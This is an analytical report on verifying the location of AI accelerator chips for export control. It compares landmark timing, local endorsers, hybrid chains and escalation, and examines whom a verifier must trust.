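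Some methods produce a best guess instead of an outer limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe one that uses past measurements to work out how likely each location is for a given delay, then returns the location that best fits all the landmarks together. The answer is more precise, but discs are better for a verifier who expects cheating, because extra delay can only enlarge a disc, whereas it can move a best guess to the wrong place. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

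### Timing and identity in the same exchange

The discs limit the possible location of the device that answered the landmark, but that device may not be the accelerator. The IAPS outline notes that most accelerators cannot run the verification protocol themselves, so the server's main processor (CPU) runs it for them.

Suppose the owner keeps a server in Prague and the accelerator in Shenzhen. The landmark in Vienna sends an ordinary ping, which the Prague server answers in 5 milliseconds. The verifier then sends a separate request for a signed attestation. The server forwards this request to Shenzhen, the genuine chip signs the attestation, and the server sends it back. Nobody has forged anything, but a verifier who combines the two answers will wrongly conclude that the chip is in Prague.

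Suppose the timed message contains a fresh nonce, and the landmark stops its clock only when it receives that nonce signed with the chip's device key. The Prague server does not have the key, so it has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The two cities are about 8,800 km apart, so the round trip takes at least 58 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. That delay makes the disc around Vienna large enough to include Shenzhen, so the relayed reply cannot rule out that the chip is there.

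The nonce must be unpredictable, because otherwise the chip could sign replies in advance and leave them with the server in Prague. The signature must also cover the timed message. In the IAPS outline, the chip proves its identity when it opens the encrypted connection, and the landmarks send their pings afterwards. If the CPU holds the keys to that connection, it could answer the pings without involving the accelerator. IAPS says the CPU should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed, and that rule needs to apply to every timed reply too.

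Signing inside the timed exchange reduces precision slightly, but a 100-microsecond signature adds only 15 km, which hardly matters when the disc is hundreds of kilometres wide. A full attestation of an H200, or the fingerprint that Tee and Happel use in place of a key, takes more than a second, which is too long to rule out anywhere on Earth. Remote timing therefore needs a fast operation in which the chip signs little more than a nonce.

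### The topology-certificate study

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* seems to be the fullest public test of landmark timing on AI accelerators. Faruk and Taylan Alpay rented five Nvidia processors for it in 2026. The test assumes a cloud customer who can run programs on a rented machine but cannot read its serial number or obtain a signed report from the manufacturer. It also assumes that the provider may have substituted a different chip, moved the job to another machine or lied about the site.

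The Alpays identify the chip by its memory delays, without a device key. An accelerator contains many identical processing blocks, and the time a block takes to read from memory depends partly on where it sits on the chip. Their program makes one block at a time read from different parts of the memory and counts the clock cycles. The resulting table of delays serves as a fingerprint. To see whether the fingerprint was stable, they ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took a new one about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 cycles, or about 0.025% of the average delay.

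A simple classifier assigned each of the 358 processing blocks in an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 to the right chip from the pattern of the block's delays. A related test identifies the type of chip. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. Its blocks fall into two groups of 74, and a read that crosses from one piece to the other takes about 30 extra cycles. The older V100 has no such division.

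The program summarizes the measurements and computes cryptographic hashes of the summary, the program code, the settings and the network measurements. These hashes make up the "topology certificate". A verifier can check the certificate and recompute the conclusions without an accelerator.

The Alpays first had a rented machine in Sofia time its own connections to landmarks. Only 30 of 48 landmarks gave a result, and the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km. They then checked whether the overlap of the discs excluded a list of false locations, from Sydney to New York. It excluded nine but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia. The Alpays ruled out Reykjavik using the machine's network registration and the Cloudflare server that handled its traffic. This is closer to IP-address evidence than to a physical limit. The timings also relied on a clock in the provider's own machine.

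The results were much better when the direction was reversed and the landmarks did the timing. These measurements used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world.

| Chip | Landmarks | Distance from declared site | Radius of smallest disc | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 167 | within 270 km | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 169 | within 44 km | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

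The difference between the two chips comes mostly from the distance to the nearest landmark. For the B200, that landmark recorded a round trip of only 0.79 milliseconds. The 44 km figure seems to be the gap between the fitted position and the declared site, so the 79 km disc is the better guide to what the timing can prove. The Alpays assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, which they call conservative. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the two discs would have radii of about 119 km and 447 km.

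One of the 169 landmarks in the B200 test replied in under a millisecond, which is impossible from its registered location far away. The landmark was presumably somewhere else. A single error like this can leave the discs with no common overlap, so the Alpays looked for the position consistent with the most landmarks and discarded the outlier. This method works as long as most landmarks are honest and correctly registered.

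Rejecting 11 of 11 decoys is a less demanding test than it sounds, because the decoys are spread around the world and a disc of 298 km easily excludes a city thousands of kilometres away. For export controls, the harder task is ruling out sites just across a border. The decoys were also only points on a map. Nobody moved a chip and declared its old site, or tried to deceive the landmarks.

The study's most serious weakness is how it connects the location to the chip. The B200 machine did not answer ordinary pings, so the landmarks timed the response from an open port, where the server's network software accepts connections. The accelerator played no part in that reply. Its fingerprint came from a separate run, and the certificate joins the two records with hashes. The hashes show that nobody has changed either record since, but the open port could still be in one country and the accelerator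 in another. The Alpays argue that the fingerprint prevents relaying because a stand-in cannot reproduce the enrolled chip's delays, but the timed reply does not depend on the fingerprint. Putting the fingerprint inside the timed exchange would not solve the problem, because a full snapshot of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for light to travel 375,000 km and back.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* lists other limits. The identity test used two different products, and the Alpays rely on earlier research to show that two chips of the same model can be told apart, which a regulator would need to do. They rented the chips only for short periods. The location evidence narrows a chip down to a metropolitan area at best and a continent at worst, and never to a rack. An owner can also cut the power, refuse to run the program or block the landmarks. The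 Alpays present the certificate as a check on cooperative hosts, and regard the manufacturer's attestation as stronger where it is available.

### The H100 prototype

At least one test has used real device keys, which makes it more relevant to export controls, but very little about it is public. Avellar and Grunewald write that a "rudimentary version" of landmark timing has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres, for its landmarks. This suggests that a verifier can rent landmarks instead of building them.

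Neither account gives any measured times, error rates or distances, or explains whether the H100 signed the timed message itself. The only available figure is a precision of about 50 miles (80 km) for ping-based verification in general. It comes from *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, and has no measurement to support it. To establish 80 km as a physical limit on the chip's distance, the verifier would need a reply within about half a millisecond, including signing, or within 0.8 milliseconds if it assumed that the signal travelled through fibre. The B200 result suggests that replies this fast are possible near a landmark when nothing has to be signed, but they are unlikely to be typical.

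### How Nvidia's own software works

Nvidia has built location checking into a commercial product, monitoring software that it announced in December 2025. Customers could choose to install the software, which would include an open-source program running on their own servers. An Nvidia official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* said that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as well as other internet-based services can. People familiar with the feature said it would use the processors' security functions for confidential computing.

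The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program on the server collects signed measurements from the processor daily or on request and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The description does not mention timing, and it presents location as a way for customers to group their machines by site.

The best available hint about the timing is secondhand. A press account excerpted in Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* likens the check to a ping whose response time Nvidia compares with a table of expected values. If that is right, the test may be weaker than a disc-based one, because a chip closer to the server than its declared site could delay its reply to match the time expected for that site.

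It is also unclear what answers the ping. If the processor signs each timed reply, a relay can only delay the reply. If the program on the server answers and the processor signs its measurements separately once a day, this method has the same gap as the topology certificate, even though the signature is much stronger evidence of identity than a fingerprint. The program is open source, so outsiders could probably check by reading the code.

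The question has become more pressing because Nvidia is making the software compulsory for some customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's processors will have to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where each one is, and that the Commerce Department will use the records in audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, but its attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can monitor the health of an H100, the chip used in the prototype, but cannot check the chip's signature.

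## How can local and remote endorsers be combined?

An owner may be able to ship a local endorser abroad along with the chips, while remote landmarks usually place a chip only to within a few hundred kilometres. Several proposals combine the two designs because each compensates for the other's weakness, and "hybrid" can refer to at least three ways of combining them.

In a chain, a local endorser vouches for the chips and remote landmarks vouch for the local endorser. In a parallel arrangement, the local endorser and the landmarks check the same chip separately, and the verifier compares the results. In escalation, remote timing runs continuously, and an inspector visits the site if a result is suspicious.

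### Chains

In a chain, the landmarks can time a device built to respond quickly. A full attestation is too slow for remote timing, but a small security processor beside an H200 could answer the landmarks quickly and check the accelerator more slowly. Something other than timing would have to show that the processor and the accelerator are together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the most detailed proposal of this kind, the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). It puts the accelerator and a second chip, the guarantee processor, in one sealed enclosure. Everything going into or out of the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which signs statements about it. Nobody has to measure the distance between the two chips, because they share an enclosure that should wipe its keys if opened.

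For the remote link, either a landmark can send the challenge and time the reply, as in the previous section, or the guarantee processor can do the timing itself. In the second case, the processor might send a nonce to a landmark in Singapore, which would sign it and send it back. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the processor must be within 300 km of the landmark. It can then check a stored map and, if everywhere within that radius is permitted territory, sign a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area".

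A regulator who receives this statement learns nothing more about the location. The landmark may learn nothing at all, since the processor can send its request without identifying itself. When the landmark does the timing, the processor can still protect some of the owner's privacy by replying late. If the processor waits until 6 milliseconds have passed, the landmark learns only that the processor is within 900 km of Singapore, which still excludes mainland China. *Secure, Private Proofs of Location* describes an early protocol that uses round-trip times to show that a device is near a local network while keeping the device's identity private.

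Self-timing, however, makes the verifier depend on the device's clock, map and software as well as its key, whereas a device timed by a landmark mainly has to protect its key. A clock running at half speed would record 4 milliseconds as 2, and the device would halve its distance bound without any sign of a fault.

A guarantee processor can also serve as a landmark for other protected devices. If a neighbouring device replies within 20 microseconds, it is at most 3 km away. The neighbour may then not need to contact distant landmarks, as long as the guarantee processor has established its own position.

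The flexHEG proposal would also use the location check to restrict accelerators, which would work only in a limited mode unless they could confirm their location with a landmark. Whoever runs the landmarks could then disable chips by not answering their requests. Anonymous requests would make it harder to single out one owner, although the proposal concedes that an operator could refuse to answer them. It also suggests that devices could accept landmarks run by several states.

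Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that the main flexHEG design would take two to five years to develop and introduce, and that location checks would take less than another year. They assumed very strong political support and had little confidence in the figures. They also argued that a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because a regulator could remotely govern a chip's use wherever it was. That argument seems to fit a treaty on AI development better than an export control, which restricts where the chip can be.

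### The embassy

Sealed computation, a proposed protocol for proving where an AI model produced a particular answer, builds a chain mostly in software. A trusted program called the embassy runs in the same protected environment as the model. It times replies from servers around the world to limit where that environment could be, and reads the identifiers of the accelerators attached to the environment.

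The harder problem is to show that the work happened there and not on some other computer. The protocol handles it in four steps:

1. The user encrypts a question so that the model's software cannot open it without a key from the embassy.
2. The software asks for the key. The embassy first cuts off its outside connections, then hands over the key with a signed statement of the time and place.
3. The software computes the answer and gives the embassy a cryptographic hash of it.
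4. The embassy signs a second statement containing the hash and restores the connections.

The software could not read the question, so it could not have sent it elsewhere beforehand. Changing the answer afterwards would change the hash, and a nonce in the original request prevents the software from reusing old statements.

An embassy can therefore endorse a computation, which a plain location check cannot do. But the endorsement shows only that the computation used no accelerators beyond those present. The software might have returned a stored answer without using any of them. An accelerator that never takes part produces no statement, so the protocol suits a cloud company that wants to prove where it served a customer better than it suits a regulator looking for missing chips.

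The embassy also runs on the owner's machine. Its code would be open to inspection, and the processor's confidential-computing features are supposed to keep the owner from altering it, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such features. Even with honest landmarks, the result can be wrong if somebody has changed the embassy.

### Adding the distances

In any chain, the distance from the landmark to the chip cannot exceed the sum of the two links:

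distance(landmark, chip) ≤ distance(landmark, endorser) + distance(endorser, chip)

If an endorser is within 300 km of a landmark and a chip is within 3 km of the endorser, the chip is within 303 km of the landmark. It can be that far away only if it lies directly beyond the endorser. With several landmarks, the verifier finds the area where the discs containing the endorser overlap and extends it by 3 km in every direction.

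The local link adds only 1% to the radius, but it does not locate the chip precisely on a map. The verifier knows that the chip is within 3 km of the endorser, but the endorser's own position is uncertain by 300 km. The chain still removes the worst weakness of a movable endorser, because the landmarks will no longer get fast replies if the owner ships both the chip and the endorser from Singapore to Shenzhen. However, it may not detect a shorter move, such as one across the strait to Johor Bahru.

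One interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes neighbouring systems that constantly check on one another, so that a smuggler would have to move the whole group. With this approach, the interviewee says, "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together". Timing signals between a landmark and one system in the group would give a rough position for all of them.

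A loose local bound makes the chip's location much less precise. At the upper limit that Krishnan and colleagues allow for a round trip inside a data centre, the local link adds 150 km, which increases the radius from 300 km to 450 km and more than doubles the area of the disc. Each further link also adds its own distance, so a chip at the end of ten 3 km links could be 330 km from the landmark.

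Ingo, Sheff and colleagues (2024) use a similar kind of statement in ProLoc, a system that uses short-range radio contacts with trusted equipment or other phones to check the locations that smartphones report. Earlier systems tried to prove that a phone was at a given place, while ProLoc proves that it was within some distance of that place. The weaker statement suits a chain of endorsers, because even when the position at one end is known exactly, the position at the other end can only be narrowed to a region.

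The sum is also valid only if the measurements describe the same moment. In their October 2025 draft, Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a stationary server refresh its location about every 50 minutes. A lorry at 80 km per hour covers 67 km in that time, which would increase the 303 km to 370 km. Frequent signed replies from the endorser would reduce this added distance, since a server on a lorry is normally offline.

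Finally, both links must involve the same endorser. It must answer the landmarks and sign the statement about the chip with the same key, or with two keys that the verifier can reliably connect. Krishnan and colleagues warn in their June 2026 draft against "mix-and-match" attacks, in which somebody attaches old location evidence to a fresh report from a machine. To prevent this, they put the location evidence and the machine's state under one signature, with a new nonce each time.

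### Parallel checks

When local and remote checks run in parallel, the verifier can raise an alarm if either check fails, or only if both do.

This example illustrates the difference with invented numbers, because nobody has published real ones. It assumes that remote timing detects 70% of diverted installations and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, while a local check detects 50% and wrongly flags 3%. It also assumes that the two checks err independently, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 installations, 100 of them diverted.

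| Alarm raised by | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Diverted installations found | Honest installations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote timing alone | 70% | 2% | 70 | 198 |
| Local check alone | 50% | 3% | 50 | 297 |
| Either check | 85% | about 4.9% | 85 | 489 |
| Both checks together | 35% | 0.06% | 35 | 6 |

If either alarm is enough to flag an installation, a diverted installation escapes only when both checks miss it. That happens in 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of cases, so the verifier detects the other 85%. An honest installation must pass both checks, which happens in 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95.1%, of cases, so about 4.9% of honest installations are falsely flagged. If both alarms are required, the verifier detects 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, of diverted installations and falsely flags 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%, of honest ones.

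A regulator that can follow up several hundred alarms would prefer the first rule. But most alarms under that rule come from honest owners, so a regulator that intends to revoke a licence based on an alarm would need something closer to the second rule.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the local check catches only installations that remote timing also catches, flagging an installation when either check raises an alarm still finds only 70 of the 100. The effect on false alarms can be worse. For example, a network fault might both delay replies to the landmarks and stop an installed endorser from reporting. If every honest installation that fails the remote check also fails the local one, flagging only when both checks raise an alarm wrongly flags 198 installations instead of 6.

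An attacker will also look for a weakness that the checks share. If both rely on the accelerator's device key, anyone who has copied the key may be able to defeat both. An auditor who visits and examines the hardware is a more independent check than a second program on the same server.

Krishnan and colleagues apply this reasoning to location sensors and suggest four trust levels. The lowest requires only a single unauthenticated satellite fix. The highest requires an authenticated satellite signal, separate confirmation from a mobile operator's network, and a check for implausible readings such as sudden jumps in position. Satellite and mobile evidence travel through different channels, so an attacker would have to fake both consistently. The levels are illustrative, and the draft gives no detection rates for them.

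Comparing two checks can also reveal a deception that would fool one of them. Suppose an auditor in Singapore is fooled by a sock puppet for a chip in Shenzhen. If a landmark in Singapore also times a signed reply from the same chip, the reply will take at least about 17 milliseconds, a suspicious delay for a chip that is supposedly in the same city. The comparison would not expose a chip hidden elsewhere in Singapore.

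Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging a cruder deception, in which smugglers shipped the real servers to China and then set up non-working copies, complete with serial-number stickers, for an inspection. An inspector who reads only the stickers could pass such a site. But the copies cannot sign a landmark's challenge, and the real servers would have to answer from China.

A list of where each chip should be is a useful third source of information. IAPS recommends a central registry because a smuggler would then have to make a chip appear to be at its registered site, not just somewhere permitted. To do that, the smuggler would probably have to obtain chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of where they will run.

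### Escalation

Avellar and Grunewald propose layers that differ in cost and intrusiveness. Remote timing would run continuously and provide the first check. Video inspections, or walkthroughs in which staff carry a camera where the auditor directs them, would periodically corroborate it. Inspectors would visit in person only for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong.

The order makes sense given how Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods. They rate both remote timing and on-site inspection "high" for effectiveness, but classify remote timing as not invasive and on-site inspection as invasive. They rate the video methods "medium". These ratings are their own judgements, and remote timing, which they mark as "novel", is the method people have the least experience with.

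Suppose a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur normally answers a nearby landmark in 3 milliseconds, then starts taking 40. The verifier repeats the measurement for a few days and asks the owner about changes to the network. If the owner's answer is unconvincing, an auditor directs a video walkthrough and asks to see the chip. If doubts remain, an inspector goes to the site and obtains a signed reply from the chip on the rack.

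At the rates in the table, remote timing would flag 268 of the 10,000 installations, 70 of them diverted, so inspectors would make 268 visits instead of 10,000. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* presents this as the main benefit of location checks, which would let regulators direct limited enforcement resources to suspicious cases.

But escalation cannot find diverted installations that the first layer misses. If visits detect half of the diverted installations they reach, the scheme confirms 35 of the 100, the same number as when both alarms are required. If visits detected 95%, it would confirm about 67. The maximum is 70, even with perfect visits, because nobody visits the other 30.

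Random visits to installations that raised no alarm would close part of this gap, but inefficiently. Visiting 2% of these 9,732 installations would take about 195 trips and reach, on average, fewer than one of the 30 that remote timing missed. The visits would serve mainly as a deterrent, since an owner who has fooled the landmarks could no longer be sure of avoiding one.

Repeating a check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest installation has a 2% chance of failing each weekly check, and the weeks are independent, it has a 65% chance of failing at least once in a year. A regulator that sent an inspector after every failure would visit most honest owners within a year. The IAPS practice of waiting for suspicious readings to persist is therefore essential, although it gives a dishonest owner more time to prepare.

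Escalation also leaves chips unchecked during transport and storage, as remote timing does. Avellar and Grunewald's shipping and warehouse checks could cover some of that period, but forged documents could defeat them. Avellar and Grunewald also draw a broader lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Similarly, every layer of verification could confirm that the declared chips are in place while the owner runs undeclared chips in another building.

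### When an extra part makes the whole weaker

Adding a second check can reduce detection, depending on how the verifier uses it. If an owner can pass by satisfying either the landmarks or the local endorser, the verifier detects cheating only when both checks raise an alarm. In the earlier example, this cuts detection from the 70% that remote timing achieves alone to 35%. The real figure could be lower, because a cheating owner would choose the easier check.

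A fallback can have the same effect. If a verifier accepts a configuration file when no sensor is available, as in the demonstration by Krishnan and colleagues, an owner could disable the sensors so that the verifier relies on the file. A safer rule would lower the trust level or reject the claim when a source disappears, as the June 2026 draft recommends when evidence gets worse.

Each link added to a chain is another thing that can fail. One endorser may vouch for 1,000 accelerators, so a thief who extracts its key may be able to give all of them a false location. If each accelerator instead signs its own replies to the landmarks, the thief has to extract 1,000 keys to do the same. The chain is worth this risk if the endorser is much better protected than the accelerators, but perhaps not if it is an ordinary server with the same weaknesses.

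Placing landmarks close to the chips has a similar drawback. It shrinks the discs and makes delays easier to notice, but IAPS warns that it may also put the landmarks within reach of the people they are meant to check. It cites a 2021 study in which controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to shift an estimated position by about 700 km. A flexHEG device that serves as a landmark in the owner's building is an extreme case because the owner physically possesses it.

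Accepting landmarks from several states would stop any single state from disabling a chip by refusing to answer. But if one landmark's endorsement is enough, a single dishonest state could approve a chip in the wrong country. Requiring several states to agree would prevent this, but would give states back some of their power to block honest owners.

The local timing proposal has a smaller version of the same issue. Krishnan and colleagues let a machine taking part in the exchange act as the verifier, which is quick and needs no extra equipment. They acknowledge that this makes the evidence less independent and recommend a separate verifier where regulations require a clear division of duties.

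### What exists today

Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a complete chain from landmark to endorser to accelerator. The flexHEG location scheme and the embassy exist only as designs, although each builds on existing technology such as confidential computing. The working code from Krishnan and colleagues verifies only the endorser's own location.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* is the closest work with measurements, but it combines an identity check with a location check. It does not compare two separate judgements of where the chip is, so it provides little evidence of how often parallel checks would agree.

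Escalation is the closest to routine use, because export officials already inspect sites and the H100 prototype is an early version of the remote layer. No published trial has yet used alarms from remote timing to trigger visits. Such a trial could show how often false alarms occur, and so how many inspectors the scheme would need.

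## Whom must a verifier believe under each design?

An export office that sends inspectors when a location check raises an alarm must trust several parties it cannot watch. It relies on the chip maker to say which key belongs to which chip, the landmark operator to report how long a reply took, and the register's keeper to record where the chip should be. If any of them gives false information, by mistake or on purpose, the office can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

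The table follows these statements from the chip maker's root key, which ultimately vouches for every device key, to the final verdict.

| Design | Link | Who controls it | What a false statement would achieve | Who else could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Root key and device certificate | Chip maker | A key held outside any chip passes as a real accelerator | An inspector who looks for the chip and finds none |
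| All | Lists of revoked keys and approved firmware | Chip maker | A stolen key or altered firmware passes | Hardly anyone, since most of the firmware is secret |
| All | The chip's signed reply | The owner, who holds the chip | If the owner has copied the key, any machine can answer as the chip | The verifier, if both copies answer at once |
| Co-located (visit) | The auditor's statement | The auditor and her agency | The chip gets whatever location she records | A second auditor, or a landmark |
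| Co-located (installed) | The endorser's statement | The endorser's maker, and the owner who houses it | Every chip it covers gets a false location | An inspector, or a landmark that times the endorser |
| Network-based | A landmark's position and timing | Landmark operator | A distant chip seems near | Other landmarks, but only sometimes |
| Hybrid (chain) | The statement that the endorser and chip are together | The endorser's maker | A chip elsewhere takes on the endorser's location | A landmark that times the chip directly |
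| All | Register of declared sites | Chip maker, regulator or contractor | A diverted chip matches its registered site | Anyone with separate sales records |
| All | The verdict | Verifier | A diverted chip passes, or an honest owner fails | Anyone who can repeat the checks on the same evidence |

A chain of claims fails if any one of them is false. Running local and remote checks in parallel protects against a lying auditor or a lying landmark operator, but not against a lying chip maker, because both checks rely on the same device key.

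### How much rests on the chip maker

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's processors, describes the first links in the H100's chain of trust. A verifier collects five certificates, listed here from the top down: Nvidia's root certificate, then those for the chip model, the authority that signs chip identities, the individual chip, and the key that signs the chip's attestations. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because software on the owner's server supplies some of the others and could substitute a false one.

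The verifier then checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads the approved firmware measurements from a second service. Nvidia therefore issues the chip's identity, decides whether that identity is still valid and defines what counts as sound firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes most of the system as closed, so an outsider can check that Nvidia approved a piece of firmware but usually not what the firmware does.

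Someone who obtained a false certificate for a key kept on an ordinary server in Kuala Lumpur could present that server as an H100 while the real H100 ran in Shenzhen. Landmarks would time the server's replies accurately, and every signature would be valid. Nvidia has no obvious reason to issue such a certificate, and the US government could punish it for doing so, but a thief who stole the key that signs chip identities could create one. A public log of every certificate issued, like the ones that exist for websites, would make false certificates easier to detect.

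The owner also has some power over the early links. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key.

### The data-centre operator as guarantor

The company that runs the building could also vouch for a machine. It knows which machines it has installed and controls who can touch them. If it is a large cloud provider, it also has a reputation to lose.

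Two recent schemes turn this into a signed statement. Both were designed for confidential computing, in which a customer runs sensitive work on a rented machine without letting its operator read the data. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine and attests to the software inside. This protection depends on nobody physically tampering with the hardware, so customers want evidence that the machine is in a well-run data centre. Using either scheme for export control would extend it beyond its original purpose.

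**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)** comes mainly from Flashbots, an organisation that builds trading infrastructure for cryptocurrency networks. Its users often compete with one another and may not know each other's names, so they cannot rely on contracts. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They reason that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in future business than it could gain.

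DCEA combines two signed statements. The first comes from the processor and describes the protected virtual machine, and its certificates lead back to Intel. The second comes from the server's TPM, or a software version of one, and identifies the software that started the machine. Its certificates lead back to the cloud provider.

A dishonest operator might pair a processor in a basement with a TPM in a reputable data centre. To prevent this, the virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public signing key in its report. The verifier checks that the hash matches the key that verifies the TPM's statement, that both documents contain fresh nonces, and that their records of the start-up software agree where they overlap. When a customer rents a whole server, the TPM's key works only if the host software started in an approved state.

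Rezabek and colleagues prove formally that DCEA prevents relays even if an attacker controls all the host software, and they have built a prototype on Google Cloud. But the proof assumes that the provider protects its machines and issues correct certificates. DCEA shows that the processor and the TPM belong together and that the provider has certified the TPM. It doesn't measure their location, so both statements would still be true if the provider moved the whole server to another country.

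**Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE)** is Intel's simpler scheme. Each server platform generates an identity number when it first starts. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that the platform with a given number belongs to a named owner. The owner, the cloud provider or a fleet manager signs this statement, rather than Intel. Intel separately signs a list of the processors in each platform, which the provider can compare with its inventory before endorsing the machine.

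When a protected virtual machine produces an attestation, the hardware adds the platform's number. The verifier looks for an endorsement with the same number and reads the owner's name from it, preferably an internet domain. The endorsement has no field for a building, city or country, so a company with data centres in Virginia and Johor would have the same name in its endorsements for both. Bronk and colleagues leave each verifier to decide whose endorsements to trust.

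An endorsement can also stay valid after the facts it certifies have changed. Intel's software makes it valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, and the format has no way to cancel a single endorsement. A server endorsed in June 2026 and shipped abroad in August could therefore keep passing until June 2031. A factory reset would give the server a new number and make the old endorsement useless, but a smuggler would have no reason to perform one. The signer can revoke its own certificate, but that cancels every endorsement made under it. A provider that used a separate certificate for each site could cancel endorsements one site at a time.

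Neither scheme covers the accelerator. Nvidia's attestation can run from inside a protected virtual machine and might extend either scheme to the accelerator, but someone would have to define how the verifier combines that attestation with the scheme's evidence.

### Neither scheme is enough alone

In their 2026 comparison, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach conclude that neither POE nor DCEA is enough alone. POE identifies the machine's owner with little overhead but does not check the host software, which could spy on the virtual machine from outside. DCEA checks that software, but the cloud provider has to give customers access to a TPM and support measured boot. Not all providers do, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think some may be reluctant to expose details of their systems. They accept that POE may be enough where the parties belong to one firm or have contracts with each other. Both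 helped design DCEA, so they are not neutral, though they are open about its drawbacks.

For export control, the difference between the two schemes matters less than their shared dependence on the provider's records being correct. A regulator wants to know whether an accelerator is somewhere it should not be, such as Shenzhen, and has little interest in whether the host software there spies on its users. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a colluding operator could remove an endorsed machine from its building, and the machine would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its inventory.

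In confidential computing, the operator is a plausible guarantor because it has little to gain from attacking its customers, but in export control it is often the buyer under suspicion. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, is a cloud provider, and its signature on an endorsement would have added little to its own assurances.

An operator's endorsement could still be useful as a legal commitment. An export licence might require the operator to sign a monthly statement naming each server's site. This would not stop a determined smuggler, but it would give prosecutors a dated false statement to use. The requirement would probably deter a large international company more than a shell company set up for a single purchase.

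### Who should run the landmarks?

A landmark reports how long a reply took, and nobody else can directly check the figure. The nonce and the chip's signature prove that the chip replied, but not how quickly.

Suppose a chip is in Shenzhen, but a dishonest landmark in Singapore reports that it replied within 2 milliseconds, which would place it within 300 km of Singapore. An honest landmark in Kuala Lumpur has to wait at least 17 milliseconds for the chip's reply, which places the chip within about 2,550 km of Kuala Lumpur. Singapore is well inside that range, so the honest measurement looks suspicious but does not contradict the false one.

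A landmark in Hong Kong could expose a false claim that a chip is near Singapore if it received the chip's reply within a few milliseconds, because the chip would then be too close to Hong Kong to be near Singapore. But the owner can prevent this by delaying the chip's replies to Hong Kong. As with landmarks run by several states, a verifier would be safer if it required fast replies to at least two landmarks near the claimed location, run by different operators.

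*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides the running of this system into two jobs. The first is knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else. CSET would give this job to a single body, even if the chip changes hands several times, and thinks the Commerce Department, the chip designers or a trusted third party could do it. The second is running the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports. For this, CSET recommends a third party certified by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to avoid conflicts of interest.

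The chip maker has the clearest conflict of interest. Each diverted chip it finds may lose it a customer and raise questions about its own checks on buyers. It would also control the landmarks, device certificates, revocation list and approved firmware. If it also gave the verdict on a chip's location, outsiders would have almost no independent evidence to compare with its claims.

The argument for the chip maker is largely practical, since it already has the keys, the software and the customers and so could start soonest. Nvidia has already made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. It also sends inspectors to customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents company control as a protection for customers. Under its reading of the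 Chip Security Act, companies would run the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

That arrangement leaves the company to decide what counts as confirmation. The Megaspeed case shows why this might matter. Nvidia had sold Megaspeed its chips and then had to count them. *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"* (박, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on an export-control list in November 2026. This does not show that Nvidia concealed anything, but a regulator would have more reason to trust the count if someone other than the seller had done it.

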